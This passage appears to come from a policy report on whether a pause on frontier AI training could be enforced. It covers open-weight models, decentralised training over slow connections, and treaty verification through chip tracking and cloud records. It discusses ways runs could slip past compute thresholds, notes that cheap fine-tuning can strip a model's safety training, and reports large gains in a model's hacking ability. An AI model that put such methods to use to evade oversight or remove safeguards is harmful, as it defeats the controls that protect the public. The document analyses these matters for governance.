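Owners can also make published models more capable by connecting them to tools, letting them use more computation on each answer or training them further. Ansari argues that so much capability now comes from these steps that training compute no longer determines what a model can do.

Tools often help a great deal. In Moonshot AI's own tests, Kimi K3 scored 43.5 percent without tools and 56.0 percent with them on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many fields. With tools, it scored higher than Claude Fable 5 did without them (53.3 percent), but Fable 5 reached 63.0 percent with tools. On a test of university-level questions with images, tools added less than two points. Once a model has a good set of tools, replacing the software around it may change little. On one programming benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 67.5 percent with Moonshot's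 own agent software and 67.3 percent with a much simpler program.

Evidence is mixed on whether more computation per answer improves a model's results. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. This example is illustrative, and no measurement supports a hundredfold reduction in general. In the laptop test, switching on "thinking" raised the smallest Gemma model's score on database questions from five out of eight to eight. It also lowered the largest model's score on writing short functions from ten out of ten to five, while the time taken rose from 51 seconds to 14 minutes. Both results come from a few checks on one machine. The published scores of larger models already include much of the benefit. Kimi K3, for example, always thinks before it answers, and its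 default setting is the maximum.

Further training can add more than either. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, released in September 2024, scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond, the same as Claude 3 Opus from February of that year. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version fine-tuned on R1's outputs, which scored 62 percent, slightly above a Claude model from October 2024. The number of parameters stayed the same, so anyone who could run the first version could run the second and gain about eight months of frontier progress on this test.

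Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a developer with far more computing can improve a model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, mostly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot announced it 88 days after publishing Kimi K3's weights. Scores rose from 56 to 70 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and from 56 to 61 percent on Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks.

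The largest reported gain was in hacking. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the share of tasks solved on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws rose from 33.3 to 81 percent, although Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent. Nobody outside the company had checked these figures, but if they are roughly right, Kimi K3's weights could support far more dangerous behaviour than the model showed at release, and a capable outsider might have been able to bring it out.

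Few outsiders could repeat what Moonshot did, however, because the company has its own practice environments and the data centres to run them. A pause on training could also forbid this kind of work if it covered training after release as well as the original run. Fine-tuning by hobbyists would be much harder to prevent, but it would usually improve a model less.

### Running many copies

One copy of a model may be enough for some harms, such as breaking into a company's network. Transformative change would take a great many copies working at once. Suppose that an organisation wanted 100,000 copies of Kimi K3 to work around the clock, each producing 50 tokens a second:

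100,000 × 50 × 2 × (104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

An H100 running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed would perform 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the work would need 2,600 chips. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train, because they spend much of the time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. At 10 percent, the organisation would need about 10,400. Either number would require a data centre, but both are small compared with the 145,000 chips in the earlier example of a very large training run. Those chips could run about 1.4 million copies even at 10 percent efficiency.

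Smaller models need less hardware. Osman describes running about 15 agents at once on eight RTX 3090s, gaming cards from 2020, using a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. At that rate, 100,000 agents would need about 53,000 cards. The cards could be spread across thousands of homes, since each agent can work on its own task and exchange only text with the others. Someone would have to organise such a network, and its agents would be much weaker than Kimi K3.

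Home computers would struggle to match the current scale of commercial use. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, one of several companies that host open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is about 460 million a second, which would occupy five to nine million gaming computers at Strata's speed. This overstates the number of computers needed, because much of the total is probably text that the models read, which takes less time than writing it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. A pause on training would ease that shortage if companies used the idle chips to run existing models. AI could therefore continue to change the economy during a pause, running mostly in data centres that governments can find.

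### A floor under a pause

If a pause began in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the best public closed models by Raschka's count, would remain in circulation. During a pause, anyone who could buy or rent enough memory would still have access to a model at least as capable as the best one already published.

People with a single gaming card are limited to less capable models, but those models could keep improving during a pause. Developers could go on fitting existing capabilities into smaller models without any advance at the frontier. On Epoch's figures, models that run on one card would reach the level at which the leaders stopped within about a year. On Osman's forecast, it would take closer to two. Both estimates assume that developers are still allowed to train small models and use larger ones to improve them, as they would be under a pause that covered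 only the largest training runs.

Consumer hardware does not by itself raise the highest AI capability that anyone has. Tools and fine-tuning can make a published model somewhat more capable than it was at release, and copies of it might help researchers find better methods. But a much stronger model still requires a new training run, and a computer that can barely hold a finished model is far too slow to train its successor.

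## Training a model across scattered machines

Machines in many places can train a model together. Developers have trained models with up to 72 billion parameters over the internet, using about a thousandth of the compute of the largest training runs in data centres. New methods have overcome much of the problem of slow connections. Gathering enough chips is harder, and the largest of these runs relied on data-centre chips that very few people have at home.

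### Who owns the machines

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two practices that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates a run across several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. The largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and a company can find that much power more easily at several sites than at one. It can also link the sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables.

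Decentralised training uses many owners' machines, connected over the ordinary internet. A contributor might be a small data centre, a person renting a server with eight professional chips, or a volunteer with a gaming card. The difference matters for premise 3 of the argument from open models, that the necessary computing will become widely available, because far more people own a gaming card than can afford such a server.

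### Why slow connections limit training

The simplest way to split a training run across machines is data parallelism. Each machine holds a full copy of the model, processes different text and computes an update to every weight. The machines then average their updates so that all copies stay the same. In a data centre they do this after every training step, over links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second.

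A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second (Mbps), according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Suppose that each exchange may take ten minutes and that a machine has to both send and receive 32 bits per parameter. The largest possible model then has:

60 × 10⁶ bits per second × 600 seconds / (2 × 32 bits) ≈ 560 million parameters

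Epoch AI rounds this to 600 million, which is tiny by current standards. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, a single exchange would take about eight days. Training it would take about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

### Exchanging fewer and smaller updates

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces how often the machines must exchange updates. Each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares the accumulated change. The researchers trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold compared with exchanging updates after every step.

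The copies drift apart between exchanges, however, and the loss grows with the number of machines. Drawing on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one machine to eight wastes as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, then 10,000 machines would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model:

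1.5^(log₈ 10,000) ≈ 6

This extrapolates a long way from eight machines, and later methods may do better. *SPICE* (2026) reports that machines on slow connections get better results by exchanging fewer values with more partners, and that this limits the loss of quality as the number of copies of the model grows.

Developers can also compress each update. Quantisation, the rounding that shrinks finished models, works on updates too. Sparsification means sending only the most important corrections. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used both to train a 72-billion-parameter model. Their method divides most of an update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each value takes 2 bits, and its position in the block takes another 12:

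uncompressed block: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits
compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits
saving: 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146 times

The machines also trained for 30 steps between exchanges, so in total they sent about 4,400 times less data than they would have with plain data parallelism. Each machine stored the corrections it left out of one update and added them to the next, a technique called error feedback, so most of the information still arrived, but late.

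Another saving comes from sending data while the chips keep working. When the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, the chips computed for about 38 minutes and then waited about 8 minutes for the data exchange, so they were busy 82 percent of the time. A later version of DiLoCo sends one part of the model at a time in the background. Together with local steps and 4-bit rounding, this reduces the bandwidth needed about 100-fold, but the machines spend part of their time working with slightly outdated weights.

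Covenant-72B's chips spent much less time waiting. Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, with each contributor limited to 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because each contributor had to download up to 19 compressed updates for the whole model, each about 2 gigabytes, which would take ten minutes at 500 Mbps. The reported time would fit if the limits applied to each of a contributor's eight chips. Even if the downloads took ten minutes, the chips would have been busy more than 60 percent of the time, so the method would still work, but less efficiently.

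Epoch AI estimated how far such savings could go. INTELLECT-1 used only 100 local steps and 8-bit rounding, and took 6 × 10²² FLOP to train. Rounding to 4 bits and sending a quarter of the values would allow a model eight times larger. Developers usually increase the training data along with the model, so compute would rise 64-fold. Sending in the background might allow another doubling in size and a further fourfold increase in compute:

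6 × 10²² × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 40 percent of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody has tested all of these methods together at that scale, but the calculation suggests that network connections alone would not stop decentralised runs from growing.

### Splitting the model between machines

With all of these methods, every machine still needs enough memory to train the whole model, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*. A gaming card that can run an 8-billion-parameter model comfortably may not have enough memory to train it.

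Pipeline parallelism avoids the problem by giving each machine only some of the model's layers. A machine processes a piece of text through its own layers and passes the intermediate result to the next machine. Corrections later travel back the same way. But these results are large, and the machines have to pass them on constantly. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. For one text of about 4,000 tokens, each intermediate result is 67 megabytes, which takes roughly five seconds to send at 100 Mbps. Getting the text through all the layers would take nearly three minutes. An RTX 3090 gaming card needs less than a tenth of a second for its share of the computation, so it would spend almost all its time waiting.

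Pluralis, a company that develops decentralised training, dealt with this by changing the model. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that forces the intermediate results to vary in only a few ways, so a machine can send them using about a hundredth of the data. This would cut the five seconds in Snewin's example to 0.05. In the paper's experiments, models trained over connections as slow as 80 Mbps improved as well as models trained over 100 Gbps links. However, the developer has to build this restriction into the model from the start.

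Splitting a model's layers across machines is also easier when the model is larger. Epoch AI notes that doubling a model's width doubles the data the machines pass to each other but quadruples the computation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

When the layers are split across machines, losing one machine interrupts training, so several machines hold the same layers and the software sends work around any that fail. Machines that share a set of layers must also keep their weights in agreement. In Pluralis's tests on models with about a billion parameters, training tolerated tenfold differences between machines and got worse only when fewer than about 85 percent of them took part in the averaging (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026).

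### Generating attempts remotely

Reinforcement learning suits slow connections better than pre-training does, because separate copies of the model can generate attempts at problems on different machines. Each machine downloads the weights, runs the model on its share of the problems and sends back the resulting text.

Prime Intellect used scattered machines to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B. More than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights, so about 80 percent of the computing could take place away from the machines doing the updates. Epoch AI does not break the machines down by type of chip, so its account does not show how many were consumer devices.

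The weights still have to reach every machine. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes, which takes about an hour and a half to download at 100 Mbps. To avoid waiting for each new version, the machines generate attempts with a version that is usually two to five updates old. The training machines have to process those attempts again with the current weights, which takes extra compute.

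The effect of training across scattered machines on a model's quality is uncertain. Kryś and colleagues cite benchmark results in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from. They caution that reinforcement learning in general, rather than the scattered machines, might be responsible. Prime Intellect ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

Other developers have fine-tuned open models over the internet. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a 36-billion-parameter model post-trained entirely on machines in different data centres. The company says it nearly matches an earlier 70-billion-parameter Hermes model. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes a method for consumer graphics cards that matched the results of uncompressed training at more than 40 times the speed over slow links.

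### What developers have trained so far

The compute figures below use the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Nous Research's Psyche network, which links data centres |
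| Node0-7.5B | 2025 | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 consumer-grade cards |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 contributors at once, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributing machines, mostly with consumer cards |
| Pluralis-13B | 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Home cards and rented machines |

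Covenant-72B is the most capable of the models with published comparisons. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it scored 67.1 percent. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained in a data centre in 2023 with nearly twice the compute, scored 65.6. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7, and Consilience scored 24.2, which is no better than guessing. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the Consilience run as proof that the method worked and says the company will now focus on performance.

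Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is not fully controlled, since the models were trained on different data. The fine-tuned version of Covenant-72B scored 63.9 percent on grade-school mathematics, compared with 79.0 percent for K2-Chat, a slightly smaller model trained in an ordinary data centre. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

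Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run without approval, and a cryptocurrency network called Bittensor paid contributors for useful work. Software checked each update by measuring whether it made the model better at predicting text. Contributors used servers with eight B200s, which are data-centre chips, although BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the contributors as "anonymous miners on home internet connections". The run shows that small data centres and people with access to such servers can pool their machines, but it provides little evidence about gaming cards.

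Pluralis-8B is much better evidence about consumer hardware. It ran for 40 days in spring 2026, while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Avraham and colleagues report that it processed about 170,000 tokens a second, with 63 percent of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre, and that the model ended up nearly as good as one trained centrally. (An earlier 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis, which Epoch AI counts among the largest decentralised runs of 2025, is a different model.) The useful work per second was:

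170,000 × 6 × (8.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, that equals about 22 chips. The earlier example, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, needed 145,000 chips. Replacing them would take about two million contributors like Pluralis', or fewer if everyone stayed for the whole run.

Gaming cards can be suitable for training. In *Puro-2B*, Chen (2026) used RTX 5090s to train a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch for less than $6,900 in computing costs. The model came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B in the project's own tests. This is evidence about cheap hardware and training methods, but not about training over slow connections.

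Claims of larger runs need some caution. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit connections in July 2025 with the telephone company China Mobile. Parameter count alone does not show how much training a model received. In March 2026, the company began training the model again in public and promised to release the weights.

The team behind Covenant-72B left Bittensor in April 2026 after a dispute over who controlled the network. Other contributors restarted its projects from the published code and announced a training run for a trillion-parameter model in May, according to BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to cryptocurrency developers. The announcement is not evidence that the run succeeded. If the model used all its parameters for every token, training it on only one trillion tokens would take nearly three years at the speed of the Covenant-72B run.

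### How much computing a network could gather

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest decentralised pre-training runs at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than xAI used for Grok 4. The compute of decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with a recent fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year:

ln(1,000) / ln(20 / 5) ≈ 5 years

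Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, or mid-2031. The runs of 2026 are behind that schedule. Twentyfold growth from 6 × 10²³ FLOP would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year, but the largest run in the table, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³. Unpublished runs may have been larger.

Epoch AI may also have been too generous about the speed of existing networks. It estimated that Covenant-72B's network performed 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, 300 times less than a leading data centre. But the average of 16.9 contributors processed about 199 million tokens in each round of 1,270 seconds, going by the batch sizes that Lidin and colleagues report:

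(199 × 10⁶ / 1,270) × 6 × (72 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

On these numbers, the data centre was more than 4,000 times faster.

To see how large a network might become, Epoch AI looked at two projects that had already gathered computers on a huge scale. Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, for medical research. Its membership surged at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and at its peak its machines could perform 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Over 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), that comes to:

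(2.43 × 10¹⁸) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This would be enough for a model of GPT-4's generation, but the estimate assumes that volunteers sustain a temporary peak for more than three months. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) puts that peak at only 1.2 × 10¹⁸. Kryś and colleagues also warn against converting the figure directly, because training is very different from protein simulation. Pluralis-8B's machines achieved only about 22 percent of their combined theoretical speed, and the same efficiency would reduce Epoch AI's result to less than 5 × 10²⁴.

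Newer hardware would make up for some of this. At its peak, Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics cards, which supplied nearly all of its computing. The same number of RTX 3090s, each capable of 3.56 × 10¹³ operations a second and running at 22 percent efficiency, would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI's figure is therefore reasonable for a very successful volunteer project with fairly recent gaming cards, if we ignore the loss of quality from using so many machines.

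The other comparison is with Bitcoin, whose participants earn money for running specialised machines. Those machines cannot train AI models, so Epoch AI compares only the investment. It values Bitcoin's equipment and buildings at about $30 billion, enough to build a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Such a site could train a model using about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would still have been a frontier run at the end of 2025.

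Long, who works at Pluralis, argued in 2024 that a network that paid its contributors could gather far more computing than any one company. He compared Bitcoin mining, which used about 17 gigawatts of electricity, with the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy, which would draw only 0.24 gigawatts. But comparing electricity use exaggerates what such a network could afford, because $30 billion buys only about one gigawatt of AI capacity on Epoch AI's figures. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the best-known decentralised-training startups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, roughly 200 times less than the value of Bitcoin's infrastructure.

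Paying contributors also raises a difficulty for the argument from open models. Long proposes giving them shares in the finished model and charging people to use it. He argues that this works only if nobody can copy the complete weights, since otherwise a data centre could run the same model more cheaply and the shares would lose their value. Each machine would therefore keep only its own piece of the weights. A network could then reach the frontier without producing an open-weight model, although its model would also be hard to shut down.

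### Why catching up is unlikely this decade

Even if the growth rates held, Epoch AI's projection would not have the two trends meet before 2031. They would probably not hold that long. From its two comparisons, Epoch AI infers that decentralised runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold. It says that this leaves room for three to six more years at the current pace, but at 20x a year the room would run out sooner:

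ln(50) / ln(20) ≈ 1.3 years
ln(5,000) / ln(20) ≈ 2.8 years

After 2.8 years, frontier runs growing fivefold a year would still be about 20 times larger than decentralised ones. A decentralised run also gets less out of its compute, because local steps and compression reduce the model's quality somewhat. The leading companies have little reason to help close the gap, since they can afford data centres that train models more efficiently.

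If a pause held the largest runs at their present size while decentralised runs kept growing 20-fold a year, the decentralised runs would close a thousandfold gap in 2.3 years instead of five. Investment on Bitcoin's scale would be enough to close the gap. A volunteer network like Folding@home would supply about one twenty-fifth of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but falling compute requirements could cover the difference in about a year and a half if they fell 10-fold a year, or three years if they fell threefold.

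Idle data-centre chips might matter more than gaming cards. At the end of 2025, the world had AI chips equal to about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centre had about 300,000. A network that attracted 2 percent of the total would match that data centre in chips, though not in efficiency. Epoch AI doubts that such a project could get more than a fraction of the world's chips, and their owners can usually earn money from them in other ways. A pause might make chips easier to get if it left training clusters idle, although many of those clusters could be needed to run existing models.

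Most open-weight developers would have reason to use decentralised training only if governments restricted large training runs in data centres during a pause. Otherwise, Moonshot or DeepSeek could train more cheaply in one place, as they do now. Decentralised training could help them avoid the restriction, but it would be slower and less efficient.

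## Detecting and preventing training during a pause

Governments could detect prohibited training in a large data centre, because they can find the building and put inspectors inside it. Small clusters of data-centre chips are harder to find, and a single chip in a private home is almost impossible to find. The truth of Premise 4 of the argument from open models, that nobody could reliably detect or stop their training, therefore depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs, an amount that keeps falling.

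### The limits in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts the full text of a treaty for a halt that might last decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit the code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Anyone with a cluster that has more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to register it and keep it in a monitored facility.

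These limits are strict. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 38 times the permitted compute, and by mid-2025 50 to 100 models exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. So they limit compute instead, and set the limit low to leave room for error and for better algorithms.

The cluster limit is meant to make a prohibited run impractically slow for anyone who stays below it. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform:

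16 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year

Sixteen H100 chips would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume 50 percent utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed. They also wanted a limit that ordinary people would not cross by accident, and sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

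Algorithmic progress would erode this protection. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two years to hold that capability back. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, it would have to drop below two within a year. The technical body's director could lower the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days, after which the American and Chinese governments would both have to agree to keep them lower. But no inspectorate could enforce a limit of one or two chips, so the treaty also restricts research.

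The next table combines the team's timetable for registering clusters with its ratings of four checks that countries could use on one another. The ratings are the team's judgments, since nobody has tried such a round-up. The power figures cover only the chips, at 700 watts each, and the times to reach 10²⁴ FLOP use the team's faster assumptions.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | Satellite images | Inspections | Supply-chain records | Whistleblowers |
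|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | Day 100 | No use | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
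| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Year 2 | No use | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1 | 0.7 kW | 32 years | Never | No use | No use | No use | No use |

### Large data centres

A site with 100,000 chips needs its own substation and large transmission lines and gives off a lot of heat, all of which satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 chips. Inspectors would also visit places with similar power use, such as aluminium smelters, to confirm what is inside. Most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few large sites, so governments could account for most of the computing power within days.

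Inspectors who find a data centre would still have to tell whether its chips were training a model or doing permitted work, because companies would keep running existing models on the same chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's limit in an afternoon.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several ways to detect or prevent training during a pause. An operator could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could check the record by rerunning a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. If the records account for nearly all the chips' working hours, too few hours remain for a large secret run. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips to slow speeds, which would hinder training but still let the chips run finished models. This works less well against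 reinforcement learning. Measuring power use alone would probably not reveal training that a government was trying to conceal.

Devices attached to the chips might eventually do much of this work. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on mechanisms built into chips, and expected it would take another two to five years to develop versions that could resist a capable government. Until then, the treaty would require on-site inspectors, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

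Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, who know how many chips a customer has reserved, for how long, and how much data moves in and out. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, concluded that such records would likely expose a customer who had split a training run into smaller jobs to stay below a legal threshold. Their method flags jobs with enough computing, speed or internal data traffic to be training, and adds up those that could belong together. They designed it to err toward false alarms because they consider a missed training run worse than an unnecessary inspection.

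Seferis and Fist did not test the method on real records. They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier run, that all of them verify their customers' identities, and that they share information about large jobs, which they do only in part today. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on identity checks and monitoring was moving too slowly. The method would also fail if the parts of a run needed to exchange almost no data. Seferis and Fist doubted that decentralised methods would work for large models, partly because the experiments they knew of used models with at most about a billion parameters, an argument that Covenant-72B has since weakened.

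Their standard of success also suits ordinary regulation better than a pause. They would be satisfied if a covert run took three years or more instead of the usual 100 days, because the frontier would have advanced by then. During a pause the frontier would not advance, so a model that took three years to train could still be the most capable in the world. A cluster limit that only slows training has the same weakness.

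### Small clusters of data-centre chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for training sites. Developers can divide a training run among several sites, and covert sites may be hard to find, but only a few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory those processors need. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a registered facility.

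The chips that people already own are a bigger problem. A registry that missed 1 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would leave out 157,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example. Chips missed through careless record-keeping would be scattered among many owners, but a government that held chips back on purpose could have them all in one place. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

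Authorities would start by comparing manufacturers' and distributors' sales records with what owners declare. They could also interview the technicians who install and repair the machines, offer to buy chips from owners, and run sting operations against illegal sellers. The treaty text gives each country 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but the proposal's timetable allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, which seems more realistic.

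Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. The reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake its location. Existing chips would need new firmware, which their owners could decline to install. Counting these chips in person and setting up cameras is more reliable.

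Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that distributed training weakens rules based on cluster size. He recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its computing capacity. Scher and colleagues had already included a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Their definition also treats chips in different places as one cluster if the owners link them to work together. This makes such a network illegal but doesn't help detect it. Whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting can help because they don't depend on finding a large building.

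In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that fears about decentralised training are overstated for now. Only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the computing for a frontier model, even across several sites, and governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Each site would still be too big to keep secret, and linking the sites would require large fibre-optic construction projects.

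Heim and Pilz's argument is convincing for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the treaty's limit is 500 times lower. Many more organisations could afford the 290 or so H100s needed for a run at that limit, and satellites would not detect them. The argument therefore supports rules for the leading companies more than a long halt with a low ceiling. Transformer also noted that a shift to reinforcement learning might make decentralised training harder to monitor.

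### Volunteer networks and consumer devices

Volunteer projects are easy to find because they have to recruit in public. Under the treaty, Covenant-72B, INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Pluralis-8B would all have needed approval, because each used more than 10²² FLOP. None used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, though Covenant-72B used almost half that much. Covenant-72B's contributors would also have had to register their hardware, since a server with eight B200s has about the capacity of 18 H100s.

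Stopping such a project is harder if its members live in many countries. A government can close a company on its territory and prosecute residents who take part, but the rest of the network may carry on. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training network yet worked without central control, although some developers were aiming to build one. In such a network, the machines would coordinate directly and replace members who dropped out, so a court would have no operator it could order to stop.

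Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would make each member state responsible for its own part of a project, even if the company, the researcher and the chips were in three different countries. A volunteer network could then continue openly only in countries outside the treaty. It would probably lose many contributors, and would be slow if it relied on gaming cards. At the speed of the Pluralis-8B network, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than three and a half years. The Covenant-72B network would take about five and a half months, but it consisted of data-centre servers large enough to require registration.

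The monitoring system would not cover ordinary consumer devices. Governments would make only "reasonable efforts" to notice people assembling large clusters from individual chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they rely on limits on research to keep such computers from becoming dangerous.

The treaty would also let people keep using models they had already downloaded, because Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop them. It would cap further training of any existing model at 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could reach that cap in about six months, so the cluster limit is less effective at enforcing it than at enforcing the ban on large new models. Fine-tuning with less than 10²² FLOP would need no permission, and that includes nearly all the fine-tuning a hobbyist could do, such as removing a model's safety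 training.

The memory limit would still affect users of the largest open models. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, so an organisation would need a registered cluster to hold the entire model in its own AI chips' memory. The published weights would stay legal, but most large-scale use of them would move into monitored facilities.

### Verifying limits on research

The treaty would restrict work on making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on decentralised training that could take place outside monitored sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help governments check compliance.

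Inspectors can count chips, which are manufactured and sold, but new training methods leave no such trail, and the experiments behind them can be small. Scher cites Barnett's finding that developers could have produced about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight H100-equivalents is half the treaty's cluster limit, and Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of that size. Inspectors also have to judge the research they find. For example, a more efficient way to train a medical model might work just as well for a general one.

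Forbidden research is somewhat easier to detect at scale, because researchers would eventually need more chips to find out whether their ideas still worked in large models. Inspectors at registered data centres could compare the code for each training run with the methods known before the pause. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. A secret team could still develop such a method, but could not use it on the largest clusters without exposing itself.

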